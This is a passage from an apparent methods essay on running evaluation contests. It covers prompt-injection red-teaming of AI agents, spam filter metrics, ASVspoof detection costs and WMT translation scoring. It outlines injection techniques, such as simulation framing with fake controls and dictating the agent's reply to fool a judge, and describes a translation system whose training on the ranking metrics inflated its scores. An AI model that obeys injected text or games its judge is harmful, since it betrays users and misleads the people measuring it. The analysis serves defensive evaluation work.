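Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called software tools (4.82%), followed by agents that operated a computer screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding agents did better because their scenarios came from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training more closely than the partly simulated scenarios do.

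The type of attack mattered less than which model was attacked. The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, text that imitates the model's own reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time, and the least successful, emotional appeals, worked 1.6% of the time.

Participants could choose which models to attack, so famous models or those at the top of the list might have received most of the attention. To prevent this, the organisers gave every model a false name, drawn separately for each participant, and listed the models alphabetically by those names. The model at the top of the list, which the system selected by default, therefore varied between participants.

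Attackers still spread their effort unevenly. They made about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 against Claude Opus 4.5, and the 50 busiest participants made up roughly 88% of all activity. Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences in attack success rates between models are real despite this. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, models with more attackers did not have higher attack success rates, and successes rose roughly linearly with attempts.

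These points are fair but not conclusive. Counting attackers doesn't measure their skill, and if a few of the best happened to concentrate on one model, its rate would go up. The straight line could also come from attackers reusing something that works, since the organisers removed only exact duplicates and an attack with one word changed counted as new. Luck or uneven attention from attackers could well explain the gap between 1.0% and 1.3% that separated Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Claude Haiku 4.5, though a gap as large as the one between 0.5% and 8.5% is hard to explain that way. An organiser who wants a firmer ranking could require every entrant to begin with a fixed number of attempts against randomly assigned models, and base the ranking on those.

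After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A contest with only weak targets may therefore produce thousands of attacks but almost no information about strong models.

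### The larger contest of spring 2025

Gray Swan's earlier Agent Red Teaming Challenge differed from the Arena contest in ways that make the two hard to compare. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the figures for the earlier challenge, and Dziemian and colleagues report those for the Arena.

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, first round |
|---|---|---|
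| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per model, on average | About 82,000 | About 21,000 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attacks | Typed to the agent or hidden in what it reads | Only hidden in what it reads |
| Length of an attack | Could take several messages | One piece of text |
| Attack must escape the user's notice | No general requirement | In nearly every scenario |
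| Scenarios in which the most robust model failed | All | 13 of 37 |

Some of the apparent progress in the last row may be real, but attackers in the later contest had only about a quarter as many attempts per model, a single message to work with and an extra condition to meet. Any of these differences would have reduced the number of scenarios in which a strong model failed, even if the models had not improved.

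In the spring contest, attacks hidden in other material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks that people typed directly to the agent, by the contest's own measure of successes per user session. An organiser who tested only direct attacks would have badly underestimated the risk to an agent that reads email.

The contest also showed that recorded attacks can stay useful for some time. Its organisers saved 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, models failed in 20% to 60% of them, and with ten attempts most came close to 100%. This was also true of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Saved attacks can show that a new model is vulnerable, but they are much weaker evidence that it is safe, because its developer may have trained on similar attacks and no attacker has yet tried to get around that training.

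### Newer models and fewer attackers

Public results from the 2026 rounds are scarcer. The October contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, had $300,000 in prizes, and Kahn reports that Gray Swan put only models with their safeguards on the public platform. For the first Arena contest on indirect injection, the organisers had asked vendors to switch off any separate filters and had turned off extended reasoning in most models. Rates from that first contest therefore measure the model alone, while rates from the October contest will measure something closer to the finished product.

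Scores on Gray Swan's tests suggest that the best models have become harder to attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack worked in any of 129 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the Arena is the rate for a single attempt. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 7% of the time, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5.

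A small public challenge in 2026 points the same way. Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, all of which failed. The attempts cost $500 in model usage, and Google suspended the assistant's account because it received so many emails. Anyone who runs a live contest on ordinary commercial services risks a similar suspension.

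If every attempt had the same chance of success, 6,000 failures would give 95% confidence that this chance is below about 0.05%. But attackers differ in skill, and as Willison points out, the failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated method would fail. A contest with modest prizes or none may never attract someone who has such a method.

Finding skilled attackers is becoming a problem for larger contests too. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, attackers broke some open models within minutes and the best-defended models usually within about a day. Attacking a modern agent takes more technical knowledge, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to keep its community going. If the number of skilled attackers falls, success rates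 will fall too, whether or not the models have improved. An organiser can check for this by keeping one older model in each new round, because a lower success rate against that model means the attackers have changed.

### Who moves last

The defender moved last in TREC and most of ASVspoof, where entrants built their systems after somebody else had finished the attacks. In MLSEC from 2020 onwards and in both Gray Swan contests, the attacker moved last. The order can decide the result. Several defences against prompt injection were published with reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who could adapt to those defences then beat them.

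The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse the Arena's data. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, it justifies holding contests on the grounds that real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to particular targets, so security tests have to change as well. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou goes further and says that static benchmarks give a false sense of security. Zou is one of the people behind the Arena and so has an interest in promoting live contests, but the failures of defences with near-perfect scores support the point.

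Attackers should usually move last when a contest is meant to show whether a defence is safe to deploy. If defenders move last, the contest measures how well they can repair known weaknesses, which is also worth knowing but is a much easier test.

Organisers can get the order wrong by accident when they add a target late. In the spring 2025 contest they introduced OpenAI's o3 near the end, when attackers had already practised on the other models for weeks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3. GPT-5.1 also joined the Arena late, in the final wave. The simplest precaution is to compare a late arrival with the other models only over the period when all of them were available.

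### How much attackers should see

Attackers could see everything in the 2019 round of MLSEC, but in 2020 they saw only the verdicts of the two secret detectors. In LLMail-Inject, a contest to attack an email assistant, entrants couldn't read what the assistant wrote. The grand prize winner complained about this, since a real attacker could practise on their own account. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge* (2025) accepts that this is true in some situations, but notes that entrants often succeeded without seeing the output. The second-placed team, from the security company Trend Micro, solved 36 levels. Its members said their experience of building detectors for such attacks gave them a large early advantage, so knowing how defences work can partly make up for not seeing them respond.

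Hiding the defence makes a contest more like an attack by an outsider. But details of a defence tend to leak, and a defence that depends on secrecy will then stop working. Giving attackers full access avoids that problem and saves them time guessing, so a contest finds more weaknesses for the same prize money. But it also makes the success rate a poor estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-message attack. This is true only in the sense that real attackers usually know less than the contestants. But they may be more skilled or have months to prepare, while the Arena contest lasted three weeks. The success rate per attempt also averages over beginners and experts, and an expert's rate could be far higher than 8.5%.

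A contest can test open and secret defences side by side. The 2020 round of MLSEC nearly did this with one open detector and two secret ones, but the open and secret detectors were different programs. To measure the effect of secrecy, an organiser would have to offer the same defence openly to some attackers and as a sealed system to others.

### Rewarding breadth

An attacker has little reason to look for a second method while the first keeps working. In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 almost identical attacks that succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. They all came from one person, who presented the situation to the agent as a simulation and supplied a set of fake controls.

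Repetition can also make the results less useful for improving defences. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by a team from universities in Canada, China and Sweden. The team ran two automated attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small language model in 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke into 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke into 33.39% and produced 4,282. The team then trained one copy of the model on each program's working attacks and tested both copies with three new kinds of attack.

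The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Its worst result was 19 hijacked tasks out of 40, compared with 11 for the other copy. A difference of that size could just about be luck, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four comparisons. They think both programs kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection mostly added more versions of the same attacks. Both programs had checks to force variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

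The prizes in the spring 2025 contest show how hard it is to reward variety among human attackers. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* gives the rules and the prize amounts.

| Prize money | What it rewarded |
|---|---|
| $86,000 | The most successful attacks, in a wave or overall |
| $45,000 | Each successful attack, in equal shares |
| $25,800 | Being the first to make a given model fail in every scenario of a wave |
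| $10,000 | Finding harmless requests that models refused |
| $5,000 | A newcomer's first success |

An entrant could earn credit only once for each combination of model and scenario, but a single method that worked everywhere could still have earned credit 968 times, once for each of 22 models in each of 44 scenarios. The first-success bounties encouraged people to work on models that nobody had fully beaten. Only the prize for harmless requests required an entrant's submissions to be meaningfully different.

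PIPETTE, a system built by the researchers who ran the training experiment, takes a more direct approach. It sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking program an extra reward for a technique it hasn't used before. It also trains the defending agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers that rewrote their attacks about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the same 40 tasks against the three models tested this way. Because PIPETTE changed both the attacks and the training, this result doesn't show how much variety alone contributed.

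A contest could borrow the idea by grouping the successful attacks after each wave and paying a bonus for the first one in each group. The groups should not be too broad. Using Dziemian and colleagues' 27 strategies as the groups would leave very few firsts to reward, because the average attempt used four of them. People should make the final decision about what counts as new, since entrants will quickly learn to satisfy a program that compares wording.

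Microsoft's LLMail-Inject instead gave more points for harder levels. This draws attackers towards strong defences but doesn't stop them from using one method against every defence. An organiser who wants to know how much damage one capable attacker could do to a particular product should reward reliability rather than breadth, because a single method that works every time is the most important finding.

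### When defenders may patch

If defenders can change the system during a contest, they will fix whatever attackers find, as a real company would. But then early and late attackers face different systems, and it is unclear which one the final success rate describes. LLMail-Inject avoided this by holding two phases, each with fixed targets, and strengthening the defences in between. The second phase showed whether attackers could get past the changes. This is probably the best arrangement for a contest that has the resources for it, because it imitates the real exchange between attackers and defenders but gives a clear result for each phase.

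Some defences are designed to change as they are attacked. The Braunschweig detector compared new files with malware it had already caught, so one entrant's attempts could make things harder for the next. An organiser who allows such defences should give every attacker a separate copy that starts from the same state, because with a shared copy the order of attacks would affect the scores.

Organisers can ask the provider of a commercial model for a fixed version, but may have trouble confirming that they got one. The provider can see the attacks arriving and could add a filter during the competition. To check for changes, organisers can save some successful attacks from the first days and run them again at the end. Many will fail the second time even if nothing has changed, because models don't respond identically each time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran saved attacks on the Claude and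 GPT models that those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again, but many did not. Organisers should therefore rerun each saved attack several times straight away, and compare that success rate with the one at the end.

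## Choosing a metric and knowing when to change it

Rerunning attacks makes a success rate more reliable, but the organiser still has to decide what counts as a success and how much it matters compared with other errors. These choices can determine who wins. In the spam track's 2005 round, the open-source filter Bogofilter ranked first on one measure and fifth on another.

### Three ways to score a spam filter

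A spam filter has two error rates. Ham misclassification is the share of legitimate messages it labels as spam, and spam misclassification is the share of spam it lets through. A stricter threshold lowers spam misclassification but raises ham misclassification. Cormack reports that the 17 filters ranked in nearly opposite orders on the two rates, largely because they used different thresholds.

Most people think losing a legitimate message is the worse error, but they disagree about how much worse. The organisers avoided choosing a ratio by using the logistic average of the two rates:

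1. Convert each error rate to odds by dividing the share of wrong answers by the share of right ones.
2. Multiply the two odds and take the square root.
3. Convert the result back to a rate by dividing it by one plus itself.

Bogofilter blocked 0.01% of legitimate mail and let through 10.47% of spam. As odds, these rates are 0.0001 and 0.1169, and the square root of their product is 0.0034, which gives a logistic average of 0.34%. The published figure is 0.30%, which differs because the 0.01% is rounded. The filter ijsSPAM2, from the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, blocked 0.23% of legitimate mail and let through 0.95% of spam. Its odds are 0.0023 and 0.0096, and its logistic average is 0.47%, so Bogofilter came first and ijsSPAM2 second.

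The second measure uses the filter's spamminess scores instead of its labels. Varying the threshold across its full range gives pairs of error rates, which form a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area above the curve is the chance that a spam message scores lower than a legitimate one. The track also reported this measure in 2006 and 2007. By this measure, ijsSPAM2 came first with 0.02%, and Bogofilter came fifth with 0.05%.

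Cormack gives two other points on the ijsSPAM2 curve, from which we can calculate what its logistic average would have been at other thresholds.

| ijsSPAM2 threshold | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam let through | Logistic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 0.23% | 0.95% | 0.47% |
| More lenient | 0.10% | 1.78% | 0.42% |
| Most lenient | 0.01% | 9.89% | 0.33% |

At the most lenient threshold, ijsSPAM2 makes about the same errors as Bogofilter and gets about the same logistic average. Most of Bogofilter's lead therefore came from its threshold rather than a better ability to tell spam from legitimate mail.

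ROC area doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, but it counts thresholds that nobody would use. For their third measure, the organisers set every filter to block 0.1% of legitimate mail and compared how much spam got through. The filter lbSPAM2, which came second on ROC area, came only seventh on this measure. Cormack concluded that each of the three measures was a reasonable estimate but that none settled which filter was best. Cormack's overview of the 2006 round uses ROC area for the main results and puts the logistic average in the appendix.

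An organiser who wants to know which method is most promising should prefer the area under the ROC curve, but someone choosing a filter to install needs its false positive and false negative rates at its default threshold.

### Scoring a detector by the harm it prevents

ASVspoof ranked detectors by equal error rate until 2017. This measure ignores what happens after detection. A voice detector usually protects a speaker verification system, and a fake that verification would have rejected anyway does no harm. In 2019 the organisers therefore adopted the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF), which scores the detector together with a verification system that they supplied:

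t-DCF = the minimum, over all thresholds, of β × (share of genuine recordings rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The weight β depends on the assumed costs of the errors, how often genuine users and attackers are expected, and the verification system's own error rates. Todisco and colleagues explain that, other things being equal, β is inversely proportional to the share of an attack's fakes that the verification system accepts. If the system already rejects most of them, detecting the rest prevents few errors, so the metric gives more weight to the detector's rejections of genuine users.

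For the weakest attack of 2019, β was about 26. A detector that accepts everything scores 1, so a detector facing this attack is worse than no detector if it rejects more than 1/26, or 3.8%, of genuine recordings. A detector that rejects 5% of genuine recordings and accepts 5% of spoofed ones would score 26 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.35. This is why the attack that did the least damage to verification had the highest t-DCF. The score for a single attack shows how much of the damage a detector can prevent, but is a poor guide to how large the damage was.

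The change of metric hardly affected the top of the ranking. In the task with synthetic and converted speech, the first six teams were the same, in the same order, on both measures, and so were the first nine in the replay task. The rankings differed widely further down. In the first task, the team in seventh place on t-DCF would have been 21st on EER. The organisers kept EER as a secondary measure, partly because it suits detecting fake audio where there is no verification system to protect.

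The t-DCF also has a practical drawback. It assumes two separate systems, one for detection and one for verification, but developers can build a single system that does both. For the task in ASVspoof 5 that combined the two, the organisers switched to the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF), which needs only one score per recording:

a-DCF = α × (share of genuine users rejected) + (1 − γ) × (share of ordinary impostors accepted) + γ × (share of fakes accepted)

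An ordinary impostor is someone who claims another person's identity but speaks in their own voice. The organisers assumed that 94.05% of attempts come from the genuine user, 0.95% from ordinary impostors and 5% from fakes, and they weighted accepting either kind of attacker ten times as heavily as rejecting a genuine user. This gives α = 1.58 and γ = 0.84. Wang and colleagues also report t-DCF for teams that submitted separate detection scores. Among teams that could use outside data, the team ranked sixth on a-DCF had the best t-DCF. The two measures can differ this much because t-DCF replaces each team's verification system with the organisers' own, so better verification does not improve a team's t-DCF.

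### Calibration

In the other ASVspoof 5 task, detectors worked alone. The organisers kept the form of the 2019 formula but set the weight directly:

β = (cost of rejecting a genuine recording ÷ cost of accepting a fake) × (share of genuine recordings ÷ share of fakes)

With the same tenfold cost and 5% fakes, β is 1/10 × 95/5 = 1.9. The official ranking used minDCF, the lowest cost that each detector could reach at any threshold. Ranking by EER would have given the same top three teams in the condition restricted to official training data.

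But minDCF uses the best threshold, which the organisers can find only because they have the answers. Someone who installs a detector has to set the threshold beforehand. They can do this if the detector's scores are calibrated, which here means that each score is the logarithm of the ratio between the recording's probability if it is genuine and its probability if it is fake. The costs then determine the right threshold, which is −log β, or −0.64. The organisers also calculated the cost at this threshold and called it actDCF.

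| Team | Training data | minDCF | actDCF | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T32 | Official only | 0.2436 | 0.9956 | 8.61% |
| T47 | Official only | 0.2660 | 0.3380 | 9.18% |
| T24 | Official only | 0.2975 | 0.2976 | 10.43% |
| T45 | Outside data allowed | 0.0750 | 1.0000 | 2.59% |
| T27 | Outside data allowed | 0.0937 | 0.1375 | 3.42% |

Both winners, T32 and T45, did about as badly on actDCF as a detector that accepts every fake. Wang and colleagues explain that the top systems gave scores between 0 and 1, which are all above the acceptance threshold of −0.64, so practically every recording passed. If the ranking had used actDCF, T24 and T27 would have won.

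Another measure, Cllr, measures calibration without fixing weights for the two types of error. For a genuine recording with score s, the penalty is log₂(1 + e^(−s)), and for a fake it is log₂(1 + e^s). Cllr is the mean of the average penalties for the two classes. A detector that always outputs 0, which gives no information either way, has a Cllr of exactly 1. A confident mistake gets a large penalty, such as 7.2 for a fake with a score of 5. One team in the middle of the restricted ranking had a Cllr of 6.63, so anyone who took its scores literally would have been far worse off than with no information.

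The organisers had encouraged but not required calibrated scores. It was reasonable to leave calibration out of the main ranking because a team can usually fix poor calibration by stretching and shifting its scores, which leaves their order and the minDCF unchanged. But doing this well requires labelled recordings like those the detector will process in use, and a buyer may not have any. An organiser who wants to compare finished products should rank them by their DCF at a threshold set in advance.

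### How people score translations at WMT

A translation is rarely just right or wrong, so WMT's organisers have had to define quality as well as measure it. For most of WMT's first decade, annotators ranked several translations of the same sentence. Rankings show which translations are better, but not by how much or whether any of them is good. In 2017 WMT made direct assessment its official method, in which annotators score each translation from 0 to 100.

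Scores of this kind are quick to collect, but an annotator can give one without looking closely. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators assess entries from the 2020 round using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which an annotator marks each error and records its type and severity. A minor error generally subtracts one point and a major error five, so a paragraph with two minor errors and one major one gets −7. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the official one, and the professionals clearly preferred the human translations.

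MQM requires trained annotators and a lot of time. Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT adopted in 2024, is a compromise. Annotators mark errors as minor or major without classifying them further, then score the passage from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) lists the scoring guidance: 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. Marking the errors first should make the score more reliable, since the annotator has just looked at them. In 2025 the organisers used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two.

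The annotators still disagreed a lot. Kocmi and colleagues had all annotators for a language pair score one shared batch and calculated how well their scores correlated. The correlation ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.17 for Maasai, and was 0.23 for English to Chinese, which had 39 annotators. Neither the annotators' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted their agreement.

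A closer look at Serbian revealed two further problems. Serbian has two alphabets, and the task asked for Cyrillic. Annotators marked every word of some passages as wrong just for being in Latin script, yet gave these passages anything from 10 to 90 points. A researcher then re-annotated 40 documents and also marked phrases that were translated exceptionally well. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the most of these, at 5.67% of its words, ahead of the human translator at about 4.2%. Scores based only on errors give no credit for good phrases, which may be one reason why literary texts got the highest scores in 2025.

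### The automatic winner of 2025

People can't score every translation, so in 2025 WMT's organisers first ranked all systems automatically. For most languages they combined five metrics. Two were language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which judged translations using a prompt called GEMBA. The other three, MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi, were trained to predict human scores. For each metric, the organisers subtracted the median from each system's score and divided by the gap between the best system and the 25th percentile. They then averaged the results across metrics. This scaling kept one very bad system from compressing the other systems' scores into a narrow range.

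Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation system with 7 billion parameters, ranked first in 15 of 16 language pairs before people judged them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the human judges, who put it in the top group in 14 pairs. The table shows where the judges ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT in some of the pairs. A range means that the differences within it were too small to be sure of. The rankings include the human translation where there was one.

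| From English to | Automatic ranking | Place given by people | Score | Best system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | First | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Chinese | First | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Icelandic | First | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | First | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | First | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| Bhojpuri | Far from first | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

The drop was therefore uneven. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still among the best systems in several languages, including Korean, and the best small open system in ten language pairs. It was clearly behind in Japanese and Icelandic and useless in Egyptian Arabic.

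Kocmi and colleagues say that the gap "may be due to" the way the system was trained. Its developers used reinforcement learning with rewards from XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA. The organisers' ranking also used XCOMET and GEMBA, but with a smaller version of XCOMET and different language models for GEMBA. Other systems fell too once people judged them, and at least some of those had used metrics in training or to choose between candidate translations. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* had warned that its ranking could favour such systems.

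Selecting translations by a metric inflates their scores. Suppose a system generates 100 translations of a text and keeps the one with the highest score. The real quality of the translations varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the metric's error varies independently by the same amount. The scores then have a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. The best of 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is 10.6 points. Only half of this gain is real, and the other half comes from choosing a translation that the metric happened to overrate. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, so the model gradually learns to produce whatever the metric overrates.

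The Arabic result probably has a second cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and metrics that aren't given the target language are likely to miss this. Several other systems with good automatic scores got under 4 points from the annotators. Training a system on a metric that misses a mistake makes the problem worse, because the metric never penalises the system for it.

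Maasai doesn't fit the explanation well. The organisers had no reliable trained metric for it, so they used only chrF++, which counts the characters and words that a translation shares with a human one. Shy-hunyuan-MT also came first on chrF++, although people placed it sixth. However, all the human scores for Maasai were below 10, and the annotators barely agreed with each other.

Lavie and colleagues provide some evidence that the problem goes beyond one system. In an analysis of systems tuned to metrics, they measured how well various metrics agreed with people about which systems were better, then repeated the calculation on a selected group of systems. Agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22, an older relative of XCOMET, but hardly changed for BLEU and chrF, two simple metrics that compare a translation's text with a human one. One would expect this pattern if some developers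 had tuned their systems to trained metrics and few had tuned to the simple ones.

The organisers also relied mostly on automatic scores to choose which systems went to human judges, and only about 20 of roughly 40 per language pair did. A system with an inflated score could therefore take a place from one that people would have preferred. Two of the automatic judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, were also competing as translators, an overlap that organisers should avoid.

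### What an attack success rate means

Red-teaming contests usually report the success rate per attempt, which has to be converted to show what a persistent attacker can achieve. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest rates in the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

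| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 200 | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 139 |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | 8 |

The attempts were probably not independent, though, because many were variations on one template, a few dozen people made most of them, and some scenarios were much harder than others. Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the 0.5% rate, failed in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Suppose attackers had spread their attempts evenly and the other 24 scenarios were completely safe. The rate in the 13 weak scenarios would then be 1.4%, and 200 attempts at one of them would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The average chance over all 37 scenarios would be 33%, about half of what the simple formula gives.

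Attackers also learn from their failures, so a skilled person's 200th attempt is likely to be better than their first, which pushes the figure the other way. An organiser who wants to know what happens after 200 attempts should give attackers 200 attempts and count how many break through.

Success rates from different tests are comparable only if the organisers counted the same things. Dziemian and colleagues divided the Arena's successes by all exchanges with the models, which gives a rate of 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging gives 12.8%. Nobody judged the other exchanges, so any success that a participant failed to notice counts as a failure in the 3.2% rate.

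The choice of attacks matters even more. When the researchers reran successful attacks after the contest, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45%, compared with 8.5% during the contest. Gemini was no longer the weakest model, since the rates for Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier were 53% and 51%. The contest rate measures how well a model resists people looking for a weakness, while the rerun rate measures how well it resists attacks that have already worked somewhere.

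### Judges and their thresholds

The Arena had two judges, a program called the tool judge and a language model called the prompt judge. The tool judge checked for one action, such as a particular command or a visit to a certain web address. The prompt judge scored the agent's final turn on one to three criteria, always including whether the attack stayed hidden from the user. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the tool judge and two used only the prompt judge.

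The threshold for a successful attack was 7 out of 10 on every criterion, a number Dziemian and colleagues took from earlier contests and did not tune on their own data. They write that scores had to exceed 7, but their sample scoring guides count a 7 as a success. An organiser should state whether a score equal to the threshold passes, because a grader that uses whole numbers may give many answers exactly that score.

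Requiring attacks to be hidden greatly lowers the measured success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of cases, and about 53% of those also satisfied the prompt judge, which gives the published 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful actions satisfied the judge, so it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of cases, four times its published rate. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by the published measure, but only about eight times if every harmful action counts. Users may be able to undo some actions if the agent tells them what it did, but not a payment or a leaked password. A contest should therefore publish the rate of all harmful actions as well as the rate of hidden ones.

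The prompt judge did not see the attacker's text, a sensible precaution because an attack that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The protection was incomplete because the judge did read the agent's reply, and some attackers dictated that reply word for word.

Judging errors matter most for the best models. If a model's real failure rate is 0.5% and the judge wrongly accepts one failed attack in 200, the measured rate doubles to about 1%. The same judge would raise a rate of 8.5% only to about 9%. Organisers can estimate this error by having people check a random sample of rejected and accepted attacks. They can also use the existing scores to recalculate the results with thresholds of 6 and 8, which would show whether any two models change places depending on the threshold.

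### Counting refusals of harmless requests

Because an agent can lower its attack success rate by refusing everything, a contest should also report how often it refuses harmless requests. These requests should resemble attacks closely enough that an overcautious agent would refuse them. XSTest, a test set that Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, does this for chatbots with 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. For an agent, the equivalent might be an email from a colleague containing instructions that the user wants the agent to follow.

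An organiser could combine the two numbers with the formula from ASVspoof 5, β × (share of harmless requests refused) + (attack success rate), where a lower score is better. Suppose model A refuses 1% of harmless requests and obeys 2% of attacks, while model B refuses 6% and obeys 0.5%. The models score equally when β is 0.3, and B is better when β is lower. If one item in 1,000 is hostile, β is below 0.3 only if a successful attack does more than about 3,300 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That could be true for an agent with access to a company's bank account, but is unlikely for one that recommends films.

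A combined score depends on the share of hostile items, which nobody knows in advance and which will rise if attackers find that an agent is easy to fool. The success rate in a contest also comes from people who were trying hard. It is better to publish both rates, let readers apply their own weights, and use a combined score only when a contest needs a single winner.

### When to change a metric

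The easiest way to test a new metric is to rescore the last round with it. In 2019 this would have shown ASVspoof's organisers that t-DCF changed the rankings in the middle of the table but not at the top. If the rankings barely change, organisers have a good reason to keep the old metric, since switching makes rounds harder to compare. But rescoring old entries can't show the new metric's full effect, because teams will build different systems once they know it counts.

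Organisers can detect a failed metric by scoring items of known quality. In 2025, professional translations into Maasai averaged 9.6 points out of 100. Either the translations or the scoring was terrible, and in both cases the ranking of the systems means little. A red-teaming organiser can check the judge in the same way, by sending it some attacks that clearly worked and some that clearly didn't.

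It also helps to test a metric that lacks essential information. Lavie and colleagues included SENTINEL-CAND, which scores a translation without using the source text. Its average agreement with people was 0.533, higher than the 0.505 of COMETKiwi-22, which uses both. A metric that can't beat one that ignores the source text should not decide a contest, and a larger version of COMETKiwi was part of that year's automatic ranking.

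Disagreement between metrics is another warning. Kocmi and colleagues used each metric's scores to divide the translations of each paragraph into ten bands. In 24% of cases, two metrics put the same translation at least six bands apart. When this happens often, averaging the metrics hides the disagreement, and the organiser should have people check a sample of the cases.

Organisers should also ask entrants which metrics they used in training, as WMT does on its submission form. If several leading teams name the contest's own metric or a similar one, its scores are probably inflated, and the organiser needs a measure that the teams did not train on. Human judgement is the safest choice, though even a simple, old metric can serve as a check if no team has optimised for it.

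Organisers should make any change to the metric before entrants start work. If the organisers of ASVspoof 5 had switched to actDCF after seeing the results, team T32 would have lost first place to T24 for neglecting calibration, a step the rules had encouraged but not required.

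## Writing and enforcing rules for entrants

Before they start work, entrants need to know the metric, what they may train on, what they must submit, what they must disclose about their systems and what will get them disqualified. A rule that nobody can check mostly penalises the people who obey it, so the organiser needs to consider how to enforce each rule while writing it.

### Training data

ASVspoof 2021 allowed entrants to train only on speech from the 2019 round's training and development sets. They could make altered copies of these recordings using outside material that was not speech, such as background noise and audio compression software. In the deepfake task, the five best teams all ran their training recordings through compression software.

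If every team has the same recordings, a better result probably comes from a better method. But the rule also excluded models pre-trained on outside speech, which were becoming the standard way to build a detector. When researchers used one after the contest, the best EER in the deepfake task fell from 15.64% to 2.85%. In the telephone task, Liu and colleagues list a much smaller improvement by the same researchers, from 1.32% to 0.82%. That task contained only speakers from the familiar source, so outside data apparently helped most with unfamiliar speech. Some of the gain could also come from adaptive overfitting, since researchers working after a contest can try many versions on the same evaluation set.

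Liu and colleagues suggested that future rounds have two training policies, one fixed and one relaxed. ASVspoof 5 did this. Its closed condition allowed only the official data, while its open condition also allowed outside data and pre-trained models, provided they did not overlap with the evaluation data. To make the overlap rule easier to obey, the organisers removed every speaker from the evaluation set who also appears in Librispeech, a collection of audiobook recordings that entrants might have used pre-trained models built on.

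Several teams entered both conditions of the stand-alone detection task. The table shows six of them, using the results from Wang and colleagues.

| Team | Closed: place | Closed: EER | Open: place | Open: EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T47 | 2 | 9.18% | 26 | 9.18% |
| T45 | 4 | 14.33% | 1 | 2.59% |
| T13 | 5 | 14.75% | 6 | 4.50% |
| T23 | 9 | 20.13% | 4 | 4.16% |
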